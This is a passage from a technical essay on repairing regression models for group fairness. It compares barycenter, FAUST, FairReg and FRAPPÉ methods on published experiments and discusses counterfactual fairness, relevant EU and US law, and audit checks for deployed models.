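FairReg finds the charges by drawing people one at a time from the repair sample and adjusting the charges slightly after each draw. This step needs no outcomes, and it uses the classifier's group probabilities in place of group labels. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan prove that, with $T$ draws and suitable settings, both the excess error and the violation of the fairness constraints shrink roughly like $1/\sqrt T$, plus terms for the errors of the classifier and the base predictor. FAUST has no such guarantee, and FairReg also handles more than two groups.

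The guarantee allows a large gap between distributions, because it sets a tolerance at each grid value separately and small differences can add up. With 201 grid values and a tolerance of 0.004 at each, the KS distance between one group and the whole population could be as large as 0.4.

FRAPPÉ leaves the base predictor alone and adds a correction to it:

$$f_{\text{fair}}(x)=f_{\text{base}}(x)+T(x).$$

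*FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2023) trains a correction $T$, typically a small neural network, to keep the corrected predictions close to the original ones while reducing a penalty for unfairness. Training requires data from some people whose group is known, but prediction doesn't require the group. Unlike the barycenter repair, the method can penalize violations of almost any definition of group fairness, including those that compare people with the same outcome, and it can handle a continuous protected attribute, such as the percentage of residents who belong to a minority.

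For linear regression, a correction of this kind performs as well as retraining. As in the identity at the start of the barycenter proof, but computed on a sample, the training error of any linear model equals the error of the least-squares model plus the mean squared difference between their predictions. Minimising error plus a fairness penalty therefore gives the same model as minimising that difference plus the same penalty. Ţifrea and colleagues prove a more general version for generalised linear models. The result does not extend to neural networks, but in their experiments FRAPPÉ and retraining also had similar trade-offs between accuracy and fairness under three definitions of fairness.

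### Experiments from 2020 and 2024

Chzhen and colleagues tested the group-aware barycenter repair on five data sets, with 30 random splits of each. They used linear models, kernel models and random forests, and compared the repair with five methods that alter training. The repair had the lowest KS distance in all 15 combinations of data set and model type, but in 14 of them it also had the highest error of the fair methods. The exception was a random forest that predicted Portuguese students' grades, where the repair had both lower error and a lower KS distance than a method for growing fair trees.

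The random forest results include the reductions method. Each cell in the first three numeric columns gives the mean squared error, then the KS distance. The last column is a rough estimate, explained below.

| Data set | Ordinary forest | Reductions method | Full repair | Estimated KS of a partial repair with the reductions method's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.020; 0.45 | 0.029; 0.13 | 0.033; 0.08 | 0.14 |
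| Law School | 0.046; 0.11 | 0.050; 0.04 | 0.064; 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Youth survey (grades) | 0.055; 0.55 | 0.065; 0.07 | 0.070; 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Portuguese students | 3.59; 0.45 | 3.87; 0.07 | 4.18; 0.02 | 0.15 |
| University students | 1.31; 0.10 | 1.40; 0.02 | 1.49; 0.01 | 0.04 |

On average, the repair's error was about 12 per cent higher than that of the reductions method, and its KS distance was about 53 per cent lower. The two percentages aren't comparable, although Chzhen and colleagues take the larger one as a sign that the repair makes a good trade. On the university data, the KS distance fell by half, but only from 0.02 to 0.01, which hardly matters, while the error rose by 6 per cent.

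A better comparison gives both methods the same error and measures the gap that remains between groups. The published figures are enough to estimate this, because when ordinary and repaired predictions are blended, the added error grows with the square of the distance moved towards the full repair. On the crime data, the reductions method added 0.009 to the error and the full repair added 0.013. A blend that adds 0.009 can go $\sqrt{0.009/0.013}$, or 83 per cent, of the way to the full repair. If the KS distance falls in proportion, it ends at about 0.14. It would fall more slowly for two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, so this estimate is probably too favourable to the repair.

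By this estimate, the two methods perform about equally on the crime data, and the reductions method does better on the other four datasets. This is consistent with the theory, because blending is the best partial repair when the gap is measured by Wasserstein-2 distance, whereas the reductions method directly limits the KS distance. If an auditor will accept a small KS distance, the 2020 results are a reason to try retraining where possible.

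On the law-school data, full repair raised the forest's error by 39 per cent, although the original KS distance was only 0.11. Parity alone is unlikely to account for such a large increase. When Generali Lince and colleagues later applied a group-aware repair to a forest on law-school data, the error was 0.008 both before and after. Given the Wasserstein-2 distance they report, the formula for the error added by parity predicts an increase of about 1 per cent. Most of the 39 per cent increase probably came from estimation or the choice of settings. For every method, the 2020 experiments selected the setting with the lowest KS distance among those with an error within 10 per cent of the best.

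In 2024, Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan compared FairReg with the reductions method on the crime and law-school data, over ten runs. FairReg's base models were trained on 40 per cent of the records, with outcomes, and its repair step used another 40 per cent without outcomes. The reductions method was trained with outcomes for either the first 40 per cent or all 80 per cent. FairReg did as well or better in both cases, which is encouraging for organisations with few recorded outcomes because in the second case it used half as many.

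### The 2026 comparison

Generali Lince and colleagues compared FAUST with FairReg and FRAPPÉ over ten random splits of three data sets. They started every method from the same linear regression, which did not use the group label, and set full parity as the target. FairReg made 60 passes over the data, and FRAPPÉ used a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The table gives all values relative to the unrepaired model, so an error of 1.06 is a 6 per cent increase and a gap of 0.07 is 7 per cent of the original gap.

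| Data set | Measure | FAUST | FairReg | FRAPPÉ | Group-aware repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Error | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| | Wasserstein-2 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| | KS | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Law School | Error | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.52 | 1.03 |
| | Wasserstein-2 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| | KS | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Communities and Crime | Error | 1.90 | 2.00 | 2.37 | 1.64 |
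| | Wasserstein-2 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| | KS | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The group-aware repair had the lowest error on all three data sets. For two of them, we can use the published Wasserstein-2 distances and group shares to calculate the minimum increase in error that fairness requires. The formula gives 0.8 per cent on Adult and 1.1 per cent on Law School, and the measured increases were 1 and 3 per cent. A different group-aware method could therefore reduce the error very little on these data without leaving a larger gap between the groups' prediction distributions.

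Among the methods that don't use the label, FAUST left by far the smallest Wasserstein-2 gap. On the KS distance, FairReg was level with FAUST on Adult and slightly better on the other two datasets. This is roughly what we would expect from their designs, because FAUST minimises squared movement and FairReg equalises shares at grid values.

On the law-school data, FairReg leaves 41 per cent of the Wasserstein-2 gap but only 13 per cent of the KS distance. A few predictions far from their counterparts in the other group would be enough to cause this difference. The remaining Wasserstein-2 gap is about 0.011 on the study's scale from −1 to 1, which could come from one person in 700 having a prediction 0.3 away from its counterpart. FairReg assigns predictions at random over the whole grid, so it may well produce a few that far away.

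### How stable is the ranking?

A second analysis in the same paper repeated the comparison with random forests and gradient boosting as well as linear regression. Of the three group-unaware methods, FAUST had the lowest or joint lowest Wasserstein-2 gap in all nine combinations of data set and base model, but the lowest KS distance in only five. FairReg had the lower error on Adult with both tree-based models, though by less than the difference between the rounded published figures.

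The two analyses give different results for the linear model on the crime data. In the second, the errors were 0.043 for FairReg, 0.045 for FAUST and 0.050 for the group-aware repair, which reverses the order in the table. The group-aware repair also left a Wasserstein-2 gap of 0.062, twice FAUST's 0.031.

In the population, the best rule that can use the group label is never worse than the best rule that can't, because it can ignore the label. The shared base model might explain part of the reversal, because it leaves out the group, while the theorem starts from the expected outcome given both features and group. If non-White communities had more crime than their other features predicted, lowering their predictions would add more error than the theorem's formula for the added error includes. But the forests and boosted models also left out the group, and there the group-aware repair had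 errors of 0.037, against 0.045 and 0.041 for FAUST. The result for the linear model is more likely due to chance or to some difference between the two sets of runs. Either way, FAUST's lead over FairReg on the crime data, 1.90 to 2.00, is too small to rely on.

FRAPPÉ's figures varied even more between the two analyses. Its error on the law-school data was 1.52 times that of the unrepaired linear model in the first and about 2.8 times in the second.

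### Differences too small to measure

Some of the KS distances are no larger than exact parity would produce. The large-sample theory behind the earlier estimates for repair samples also applies to test sets. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ people in the test set, the expected KS distance between samples from identical distributions is about

$$0.87\sqrt{\frac1{n_A}+\frac1{n_B}}.$$

The next table compares this figure with the distances for the linear models in the second analysis. Generali Lince and colleagues measured these distances at 50 cut-offs, which can underestimate them but not overestimate them.

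| Data set | Expected under exact parity | Group-aware repair | FAUST | FairReg | FRAPPÉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.022 |
| Law School | 0.037 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.034 |
| Communities and Crime | at least 0.087 | 0.106 | 0.094 | 0.112 | 0.113 |

On the law-school and crime data, the disparity for all four methods is close to the level expected under exact parity, so their ranking is not informative. The crime test set has only about 400 communities. Adult is the only test set large enough to show a real difference, and there FAUST and FairReg left some disparity that the group-aware repair removed. FRAPPÉ nearly matched the group-aware repair on disparity in this analysis, but it had a higher error of 0.018, compared with 0.017 for FAUST and FairReg and 0.016 for the group-aware repair.

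### Comparison with a constant prediction

Relative errors also hide how much of a model's usefulness is left. A repair is only worthwhile if its error is lower than that of a constant prediction. On the crime data, Generali Lince and colleagues give an error of 0.055 for the constant prediction and 0.022 for the unrepaired linear model. The model therefore explains about 60 per cent of the variation in crime rates. Applying the relative errors in the main table, we get these approximate shares after repair:

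| Method | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| No repair | 60% |
| Group-aware repair | 34% |
| FAUST | 24% |
| FairReg | 20% |
| FRAPPÉ | 5% |

Without FAUST, the linear model explains only about a tenth of the variation in the law-school grades, so the 5 per cent increase in error under FAUST may remove nearly half of what the model could predict. The estimate of nearly half is very rough because the published errors are rounded. On the same data, FRAPPÉ's error was well above that of the constant prediction, and FRAPPÉ still left two-thirds of the Wasserstein-2 gap.

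FRAPPÉ's additive form can't explain its poor results, because a correction that subtracted the base prediction and added the average would have reproduced the constant prediction, and a network of that size can come close to this for a linear base model. Generali Lince and colleagues blame unstable training when the fairness penalty is very large. They kept the original implementation's fixed learning rate, so smaller training steps might have helped. Testing at full parity also puts FRAPPÉ at a disadvantage, because it is designed for partial trade-offs between fairness and error. An organisation that wants only a moderate reduction in the gap should not rule it out because of these figures.

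### Who ran the tests, and on what

In all of these experiments, the researchers compared their own method with other people's, and theirs did as well or better. This can happen without bad faith, because people know how to tune the method they invented and tend to choose a measure that suits its purpose. Shilova and colleagues were promoting their own boosting method, so their finding that the barycenter repair did about as well is some evidence in the repair's favor.

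The experiments also use a narrow range of data. Communities and Crime and Law School appear in the 2020, 2024 and 2026 experiments. Both describe the United States in the 1990s, as does Adult, which comes from the 1994 census. The Adult task, predicting age, is also artificial, because researchers normally use those records to classify people by income and few organisations would need to repair a model that predicts age. None of the three data sets contains salaries or premiums as a numerical outcome, and each has only two groups in the 2026 comparison.

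When the label is available, the theorem supports the barycenter repair more strongly than these experiments do. The experiments mainly show that the repair comes close to the theoretical minimum with a sample of ordinary size. Without the label, the evidence supports FAUST if the size of the remaining gaps matters, but gives little reason to prefer it to FairReg if only the KS distance matters. With three or more groups, FairReg is more practical than FAUST.

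Two methods can also have the same error and the same gap and still treat people differently. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fairness Through Matching* that every classifier with exact parity implicitly matches people in one group with people in the other, and that some of these matchings are unreasonable. Models they trained only for group parity could still be unfair within subsets of the population. A salary model could satisfy parity overall but predict too little for group A among engineers and too much among nurses, and neither the mean squared error nor the KS distance would reveal it.

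## Judging whether a repaired model is fit to use

An organisation has to decide whether it wants equal prediction distributions before it measures how well a repair works. Parity conflicts with accurate group averages whenever the groups' average outcomes differ. In the running example, the repair gives both groups a mean prediction of 36, although expected salaries average 30 in group A and 38 in group B. Every fair rule gives both groups the same mean prediction, so none can match both averages. Bias in the group averages accounts for 12 of the 13.2 that parity adds to the mean squared error.

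The conflict also affects individual predictions. A model is calibrated within groups if, among members of group $s$ who receive the prediction $v$, the outcome averages $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid g(X,S)=v,\,S=s]=v.$$

Among people with a repaired prediction of 33, members of group A earn 24 on average and members of group B earn 36. An auditor who pools the groups finds an average of $0.25\times24+0.75\times36=33$, so the model appears calibrated. The same happens at every repaired value, because the barycenter averages the groups' base predictions at each rank. An auditor therefore has to test calibration separately in each group.

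### When the recorded outcome is itself unfair

The case for accepting this bias is strongest when recorded outcomes reflect discrimination. Suppose the market pays group B properly and underpays group A, and discrimination causes the same fraction $d$ of the gap at every rank. We can then measure error against the salaries people ought to earn. With $W^2$ for the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the groups (70.4 in the example), the mean squared error is $p_Ad^2W^2$ without a repair and

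$$p_A\bigl(p_B(1-2d)+d^2\bigr)W^2$$

after a full one. The repair reduces this error only if $d$ is greater than one half, whatever the sizes of the groups. Among partial repairs that blend the base and fair predictions, the best one closes exactly the fraction $d$ of the gap.

| Share of the gap due to discrimination | No repair | Full repair | Repair that closes that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 13.2 | 0 |
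| 25% | 1.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 17.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Even when discrimination causes the whole gap, the full repair leaves an error of 4.4, because it lowers group B's predictions as well as raising group A's. Mapping group A's predictions onto group B's distribution would leave no error. An employer rarely knows $d$, but a pay study that compares people doing the same work may give a plausible range for it.

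Parity can also be defended without assuming that the market makes errors. If group A earns less because its members went to worse schools, the pay gap may reflect real differences in skill. A public employer can still decide that applicants should not be paid less because of their schooling, and deliberately accept inaccurate group averages as a result.

### When equal predictions do harm

Equal distributions are much harder to defend when a prediction determines how much help someone gets or how much risk they take on. If the numbers in the example were hours of home care needed each month, members of group B, the needier group, would get 2 hours too few on average. If group B made up only a quarter of the population, the average shortfall would be 6 hours. In lending, if a model overstates what members of one group can repay, they get larger loans and default more often.

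An insurer also needs accurate totals. A portfolio drawn only from group B would have predicted claims of 36 per policy and actual claims of 38, so its reserves would be about 5 per cent short. Prices may also affect who buys the policies. If premiums of 36 attracted members of group B until they held 90 per cent of the policies, claims would average 37.2. The insurer can set reserves from the original predictions and use the repaired ones only for premiums, but the premiums could still change who buys the policies.

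If a care model uses past spending as its outcome, and one group had less access to doctors, an accurate prediction of spending understates that group's need. A repair might help, but predicting a better measure of need would address the cause.

### Equalising only unjustified differences

An organisation may consider the causes of some gaps legitimate. Chiappa and colleagues describe a college where women apply more often to departments with low admission rates. Treating a woman differently from an equally qualified man in the same department is unfair, but the college may not consider itself responsible for applicants' choice of department. Their path-specific criterion removes the direct influence of sex on the prediction and keeps its influence through department choice.

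Conditional parity, a simpler version of this idea, requires equal distributions only among people with the same value of a chosen variable. Suppose a college has two departments, one that admits 60 per cent of applicants and one that admits 20 per cent, regardless of sex. If 40 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women apply to the more selective department, the college admits 44 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women. Parity within departments already holds, but full parity would require a large correction. To repair a regression model for conditional parity, we rank people by prediction within their group and department, then replace each prediction with the average of the groups' predictions at that rank in that department.

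The choice of conditioning variable matters. If the college's own staff had steered women towards the selective department, conditioning on department would hide the effect of that steering. Job grade raises the same concern in a salary model, because discrimination in promotion affects it.

### Conditioning on a latent variable

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, condition on a latent variable $V$, which is not observed directly. In their example, $V$ is a student's intrinsic ability. Ability, group and random disturbances produce coursework, which produces a later grade. Counterfactual fairness requires the student's prediction to have the same distribution as it would if the student had the same ability but belonged to the other group. To find that distribution, the method estimates the student's $V$ and draws new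 coursework from the other group's distribution at that $V$. Each draw includes fresh disturbances, so the student's own bad luck, such as a noisy neighbour, does not carry over.

The method makes two strong causal assumptions. Ability must have the same distribution in every group, and a known function must recover it exactly from a student's features and group. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to parity among people with the same $V$, and the most accurate rule has a familiar form:

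$$g^*(x,s)=\sum_{s'}p_{s'}\,Q_{s'\mid v}\bigl(F_{s\mid v}(f^*(x,s))\bigr).$$

The subscript $v$ means that each distribution includes only people with the same latent value as the person whose prediction we are repairing.

This requirement is stricter than full parity. Since $V$ has the same distribution in every group, parity at each value of $V$ implies parity overall, so the counterfactual repair can't have a lower error than the ordinary one. Conditioning on department can leave a difference between groups because men and women choose different departments, but here the causal model rules out any such difference in ability.

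In one simulation, the stricter counterfactual repair loses more accuracy than the ordinary repair. $V$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the outcome is close to $V+e$ in one group and $-V+e$ in the other, where the model can observe $e$. For people with $V=0.9$ and $e=0$, the base predictions are 0.9 in the first group and −0.9 in the second. The ordinary repair moves each group 0.5 towards the other, so it predicts 0.4 and −0.4. The two distributions now match, but these two predictions still differ by 0.8 even though $V$ is the same. The counterfactual repair predicts $e$ for everyone, so both people get 0. It adds about 0.33 to the mean squared error, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary repair. An earlier method by Kusner and colleagues, which predicts from $V$ alone, adds 0.42 because it also ignores $e$.

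$V$ is continuous, so the estimator divides its range into equal intervals and runs the sorting procedure in each. With narrower intervals, the people being compared are more similar, but each interval contains fewer people from each group. For two groups and 10,000 people, the recommended formula gives 15 intervals, assuming that a change in $V$ shifts the share below any cut-off by at most the same amount. A group with a quarter of the population then has about 170 people per interval on average.

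Generali Lince and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the remaining unfairness, averaged over $V$, shrinks at least as fast as $(\ln n/n)^{1/3}$. They also show that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can approach the best counterfactually fair rule faster than this in every population that meets their conditions. But the constant in the fairness bound is very large. With predictions between −1 and 1 and the settings above, the bound is 5.5 at 10,000 people, although this measure of unfairness can't exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only at about 2.6 million people. In the simulations, unfairness was already below 0.00001 at about 2,000 people, so the theorem shows how the method scales but isn't useful for choosing a sample size.

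### The estimate of $V$ decides the result

Generali Lince and colleagues also predicted first-year law-school grades for Black and White students. The table shows the results of their repair with three estimates of $V$: a causal model of grades and test scores, a neural network that compresses each student's record into one number, and the same network with a penalty that makes this number similar in both groups. All values are relative to the unrepaired model, and the gaps are measured with squared Wasserstein-2 distances.

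| Estimate of $V$ | Mean squared error | Gap at equal $V$ | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | 1.11 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Network | 1.01 | 29% | 72% |
| Network with penalty | 1.05 | 1% | 1% |

With the causal model, the ordinary repair had almost the same error as the counterfactual repair but left 9 per cent of the gap at equal $V$. The experiment provides little evidence about accuracy in use, though, because the base predictor used each student's inferred ability as an input. The causal model inferred this ability partly from the first-year grade, which is the outcome to be predicted and which a school doesn't have when it assesses an applicant.

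The plain network has the lowest error because the repair changes its predictions very little. The network's number contains information about race, so students with the same number already have similar predictions in both groups, and most of the overall gap remains. On the Communities and Crime data, the repair also left more of the overall gap with the plain network (15 per cent) than with the penalised one (0.1 per cent).

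An organisation can test whether its estimate of $V$ has the same distribution in each group, and it should reject an estimate that fails. Passing the test doesn't show that the estimate measures ability, or that ability is equally distributed across groups. If most people accept an observed variable as a legitimate reason for a difference, conditioning on that variable is easier to defend than relying on the estimate.

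### What the law allows at prediction time

A group-aware repair involves disparate treatment, which EU law prohibits for sex in insurance premiums. Directive 2004/113 bars differences in individuals' premiums that result from using sex as a factor, but it originally let member states exempt insurers that had accurate actuarial data. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down this exemption in its Test-Achats ruling of 1 March 2011, with effect from 21 December 2012.

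Suppose an insurer prices by mileage and type of car, and men's premiums are higher on average. A man and a woman with the same car and mileage pay the same premium. A group-aware repair would charge the woman more than the man, which appears to be what the directive forbids. The ruling concerns individual premiums and does not require men's and women's premiums to have equal distributions.

In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination in hiring and pay by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A 1991 amendment also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, on these grounds. Congress was responding to "race norming", which reported applicants' percentile ranks within their own racial group. The barycenter repair also begins by calculating each person's percentile rank within their group. A court might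 not treat a salary prediction as a test score, but an employer that used repaired scores to select applicants would run an obvious legal risk.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act similarly forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex. Special purpose credit programmes had offered lenders one way to take these characteristics into account, but a rule of 22 April 2026 bars them from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator.)

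The same rule removed disparate impact from the CFPB's lending regulation, where it had been since 1977. Under this doctrine, a policy can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. NCLC, a consumer-law organisation that opposes the change, links it in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* to an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

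Other agencies have followed. In June the Justice Department called the employment guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional, partly because they "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making" (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule in July (ABC News, 2026, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*), and the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate impact cases in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw its guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

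The disparate-impact doctrine survives in federal and state law. Title VII has contained a disparate-impact provision since 1991, and a Justice Department opinion doesn't bind the courts. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also keep strict rules, as American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* reports. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association sued to overturn the CFPB's rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Mortgage lenders have sued to block New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

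For US employers and lenders, the federal changes reduce the pressure to close a gap between groups and make it riskier to use group labels to close one. Using the labels only to measure gaps and to choose between models that don't take the labels as input carries less legal risk than a group-aware repair.

### Checks before use

The checks below require a sample of people whose data was not used to train the model, fit the repair or choose a tolerance. Some checks also require those people's outcomes.

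| Check | Sign of trouble | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining gap | The upper confidence limit exceeds the tolerance | Enlarge the repair sample, or the test sample if the interval is wide |
| Small groups | A new random split of the repair data changes predictions markedly | Collect more repair data, or seek parity only at a few thresholds |
| Tails | A handful of people produce most of the Wasserstein gap | Compare shares above high cut-offs; send extreme cases to a person |
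| Ties | Many members of a group share one base prediction | Add noise, and store each person's draw |
| Intersections | Each attribute passes, but combinations such as older women differ | Repair the combinations directly where data allow |
| Error and bias by group | Bias differs from the average change made by the repair | Correct the base predictor, then repair again |
| Order within groups | Predictions rank outcomes well in one group and badly in another | Find better features or more training data for that group |
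| Individual changes | Very large moves, or big differences between near-identical people | Smooth the quantile functions, or use a partial repair |
| Decisions at a cut-off | Selection rates differ once staff apply other criteria | Repair the final score, or review the other criteria |
| Drift | New people's within-group ranks are no longer uniform | Rebuild the sorted lists; retrain if outcomes have changed |

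### How certain is the remaining gap?

The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which Charpentier and colleagues recommend for gaps at thresholds, also gives an interval for the whole KS distance. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ people in the test set, the true distance lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{2n_A}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{2n_B}}$$

of the measured one with at least 95 per cent confidence. For 1,000 people in group A and 3,000 in group B, this margin is 0.074. A measured distance of 0.05 is therefore compatible with exact parity and with a true distance of 0.12. The interval is cautious, but a single figure of 0.05 would suggest far more certainty than the data support. To show that the distance is below 0.1 after measuring 0.04, an auditor would need about 2,400 people in each group.

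Wasserstein distances have no equally simple confidence interval. The usual approach is the bootstrap, which draws new samples of the same size from each group's test data, with replacement, and recalculates the distance perhaps 2,000 times. The bootstrap is unreliable near exact parity, because two random samples always differ a little and the distance can't fall below zero. Shuffling the group labels and recalculating shows how large a distance chance alone would produce. An auditor should do both, and should repeat the calculation without the top and bottom 1 per cent of each group's predictions. A sharp fall would mean that most of the distance comes from the tails, where there are few data: in a group of 1,000, the top 1 per cent is only ten people.

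Intersectional checks can produce many false alarms. The 48 combinations of sex, ethnicity and age in the earlier example form 1,128 pairs, and even if every pair had exact parity, tests at the 5 per cent level would flag about 56 of them. Comparing each combination with everyone else and using a stricter significance level reduces false alarms. Intersectional checks matter most after a sequential repair, which can leave gaps between combinations in place.

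### Errors that parity hides

Suppose the base predictor's predictions are 4 too low for everyone in group A. Their ranks within the group don't change, so the repair still achieves parity, but everyone's repaired prediction, in both groups, falls by 1. Comparing prediction distributions can't detect this error, but outcome data make it possible to calculate the bias. Group A's mean prediction rises from 26 to 35 while its mean outcome is 30, so the repaired predictions are 5 too high on average. Subtracting the 9 that the repair added gives the base predictor's own bias, $5-9=-4$.

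The repair also preserves an incorrect or unfair order within a group, and the fairness guarantee from Chzhen and colleagues still holds. If we shuffle group A's base predictions in the running example, so that chance decides who ranks highest, the group still ends with the same five repaired values and the KS distance is still zero. But the mean squared difference between group A's repaired predictions and its expected salaries rises from 39.6 to 134.

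A model's ranking errors within a group can be systematic. If it ranks part-time workers in group A below equally skilled full-time workers, the repair raises both but keeps the part-time workers behind. The repair uses only predictions and group labels, so it lacks the information to correct the order. To find such errors, an auditor can take pairs of people from the same group and count how often the person with the higher prediction also has the higher outcome. A rate of 50 per cent is no better than chance. Comparing mean predictions with mean outcomes for smaller sets, such as part-time workers, can locate the problem, unless the recorded outcomes are also unfair to them.

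### From predictions to decisions

The average change can be small even when a few people's predictions change a lot. An auditor should therefore report the median, the 95th percentile and the largest change for each group. The auditor should also test stability by moving each base prediction up and down by its typical error. A jump like the one from 38.25 to 47.25 in the small repair example would be hard to explain to the applicant.

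Parity guarantees equal selection rates at every cut-off only if selection depends on the prediction alone. For the employer that reserves a senior grade for predictions above 37, full repair brings both groups' selection rates to 40 per cent and changes the decision for 20 per cent of the population. The expected salaries of those selected average 38 in group A and 44 in group B. This difference may not be a concern if the market underpays group A, but if salaries reflect performance fairly, the employer should expect a difference in later performance.

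Managers' overrides can break parity, and so can combining the prediction with an interview score, so the final decisions need their own check.

### After deployment

The repair looks up new people's ranks in old lists, so it becomes less accurate as the population changes. Suppose that in the running example, every base prediction in group A rises by 4 after a change in its local job market, and the employer keeps the old lists. Two-fifths of group A now have the top rank instead of one-fifth. The group's mean repaired prediction rises to 38.8 while group B's stays at 36, and the KS distance returns to 0.2.

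Checking whether a group's base predictions have shifted doesn't require outcomes. Each tenth of the rank scale should contain about a tenth of the group's new applicants. With 400 new applicants and 600 people in the group's rank half, a KS distance above about 0.09 between their base predictions would be unusual if nothing had changed. If the predictions have shifted, rebuilding the lists restores parity. If the relationship between features and outcomes has also changed, the base predictor needs retraining. That change will appear as bias by group once outcomes arrive.

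The employer's own decisions can also change the data. If it pays the repaired salaries and later trains on its payroll, the next base predictor will show a smaller gap even if the outside market hasn't changed. The employer needs to keep collecting salaries from other employers to know whether the market still has a gap.
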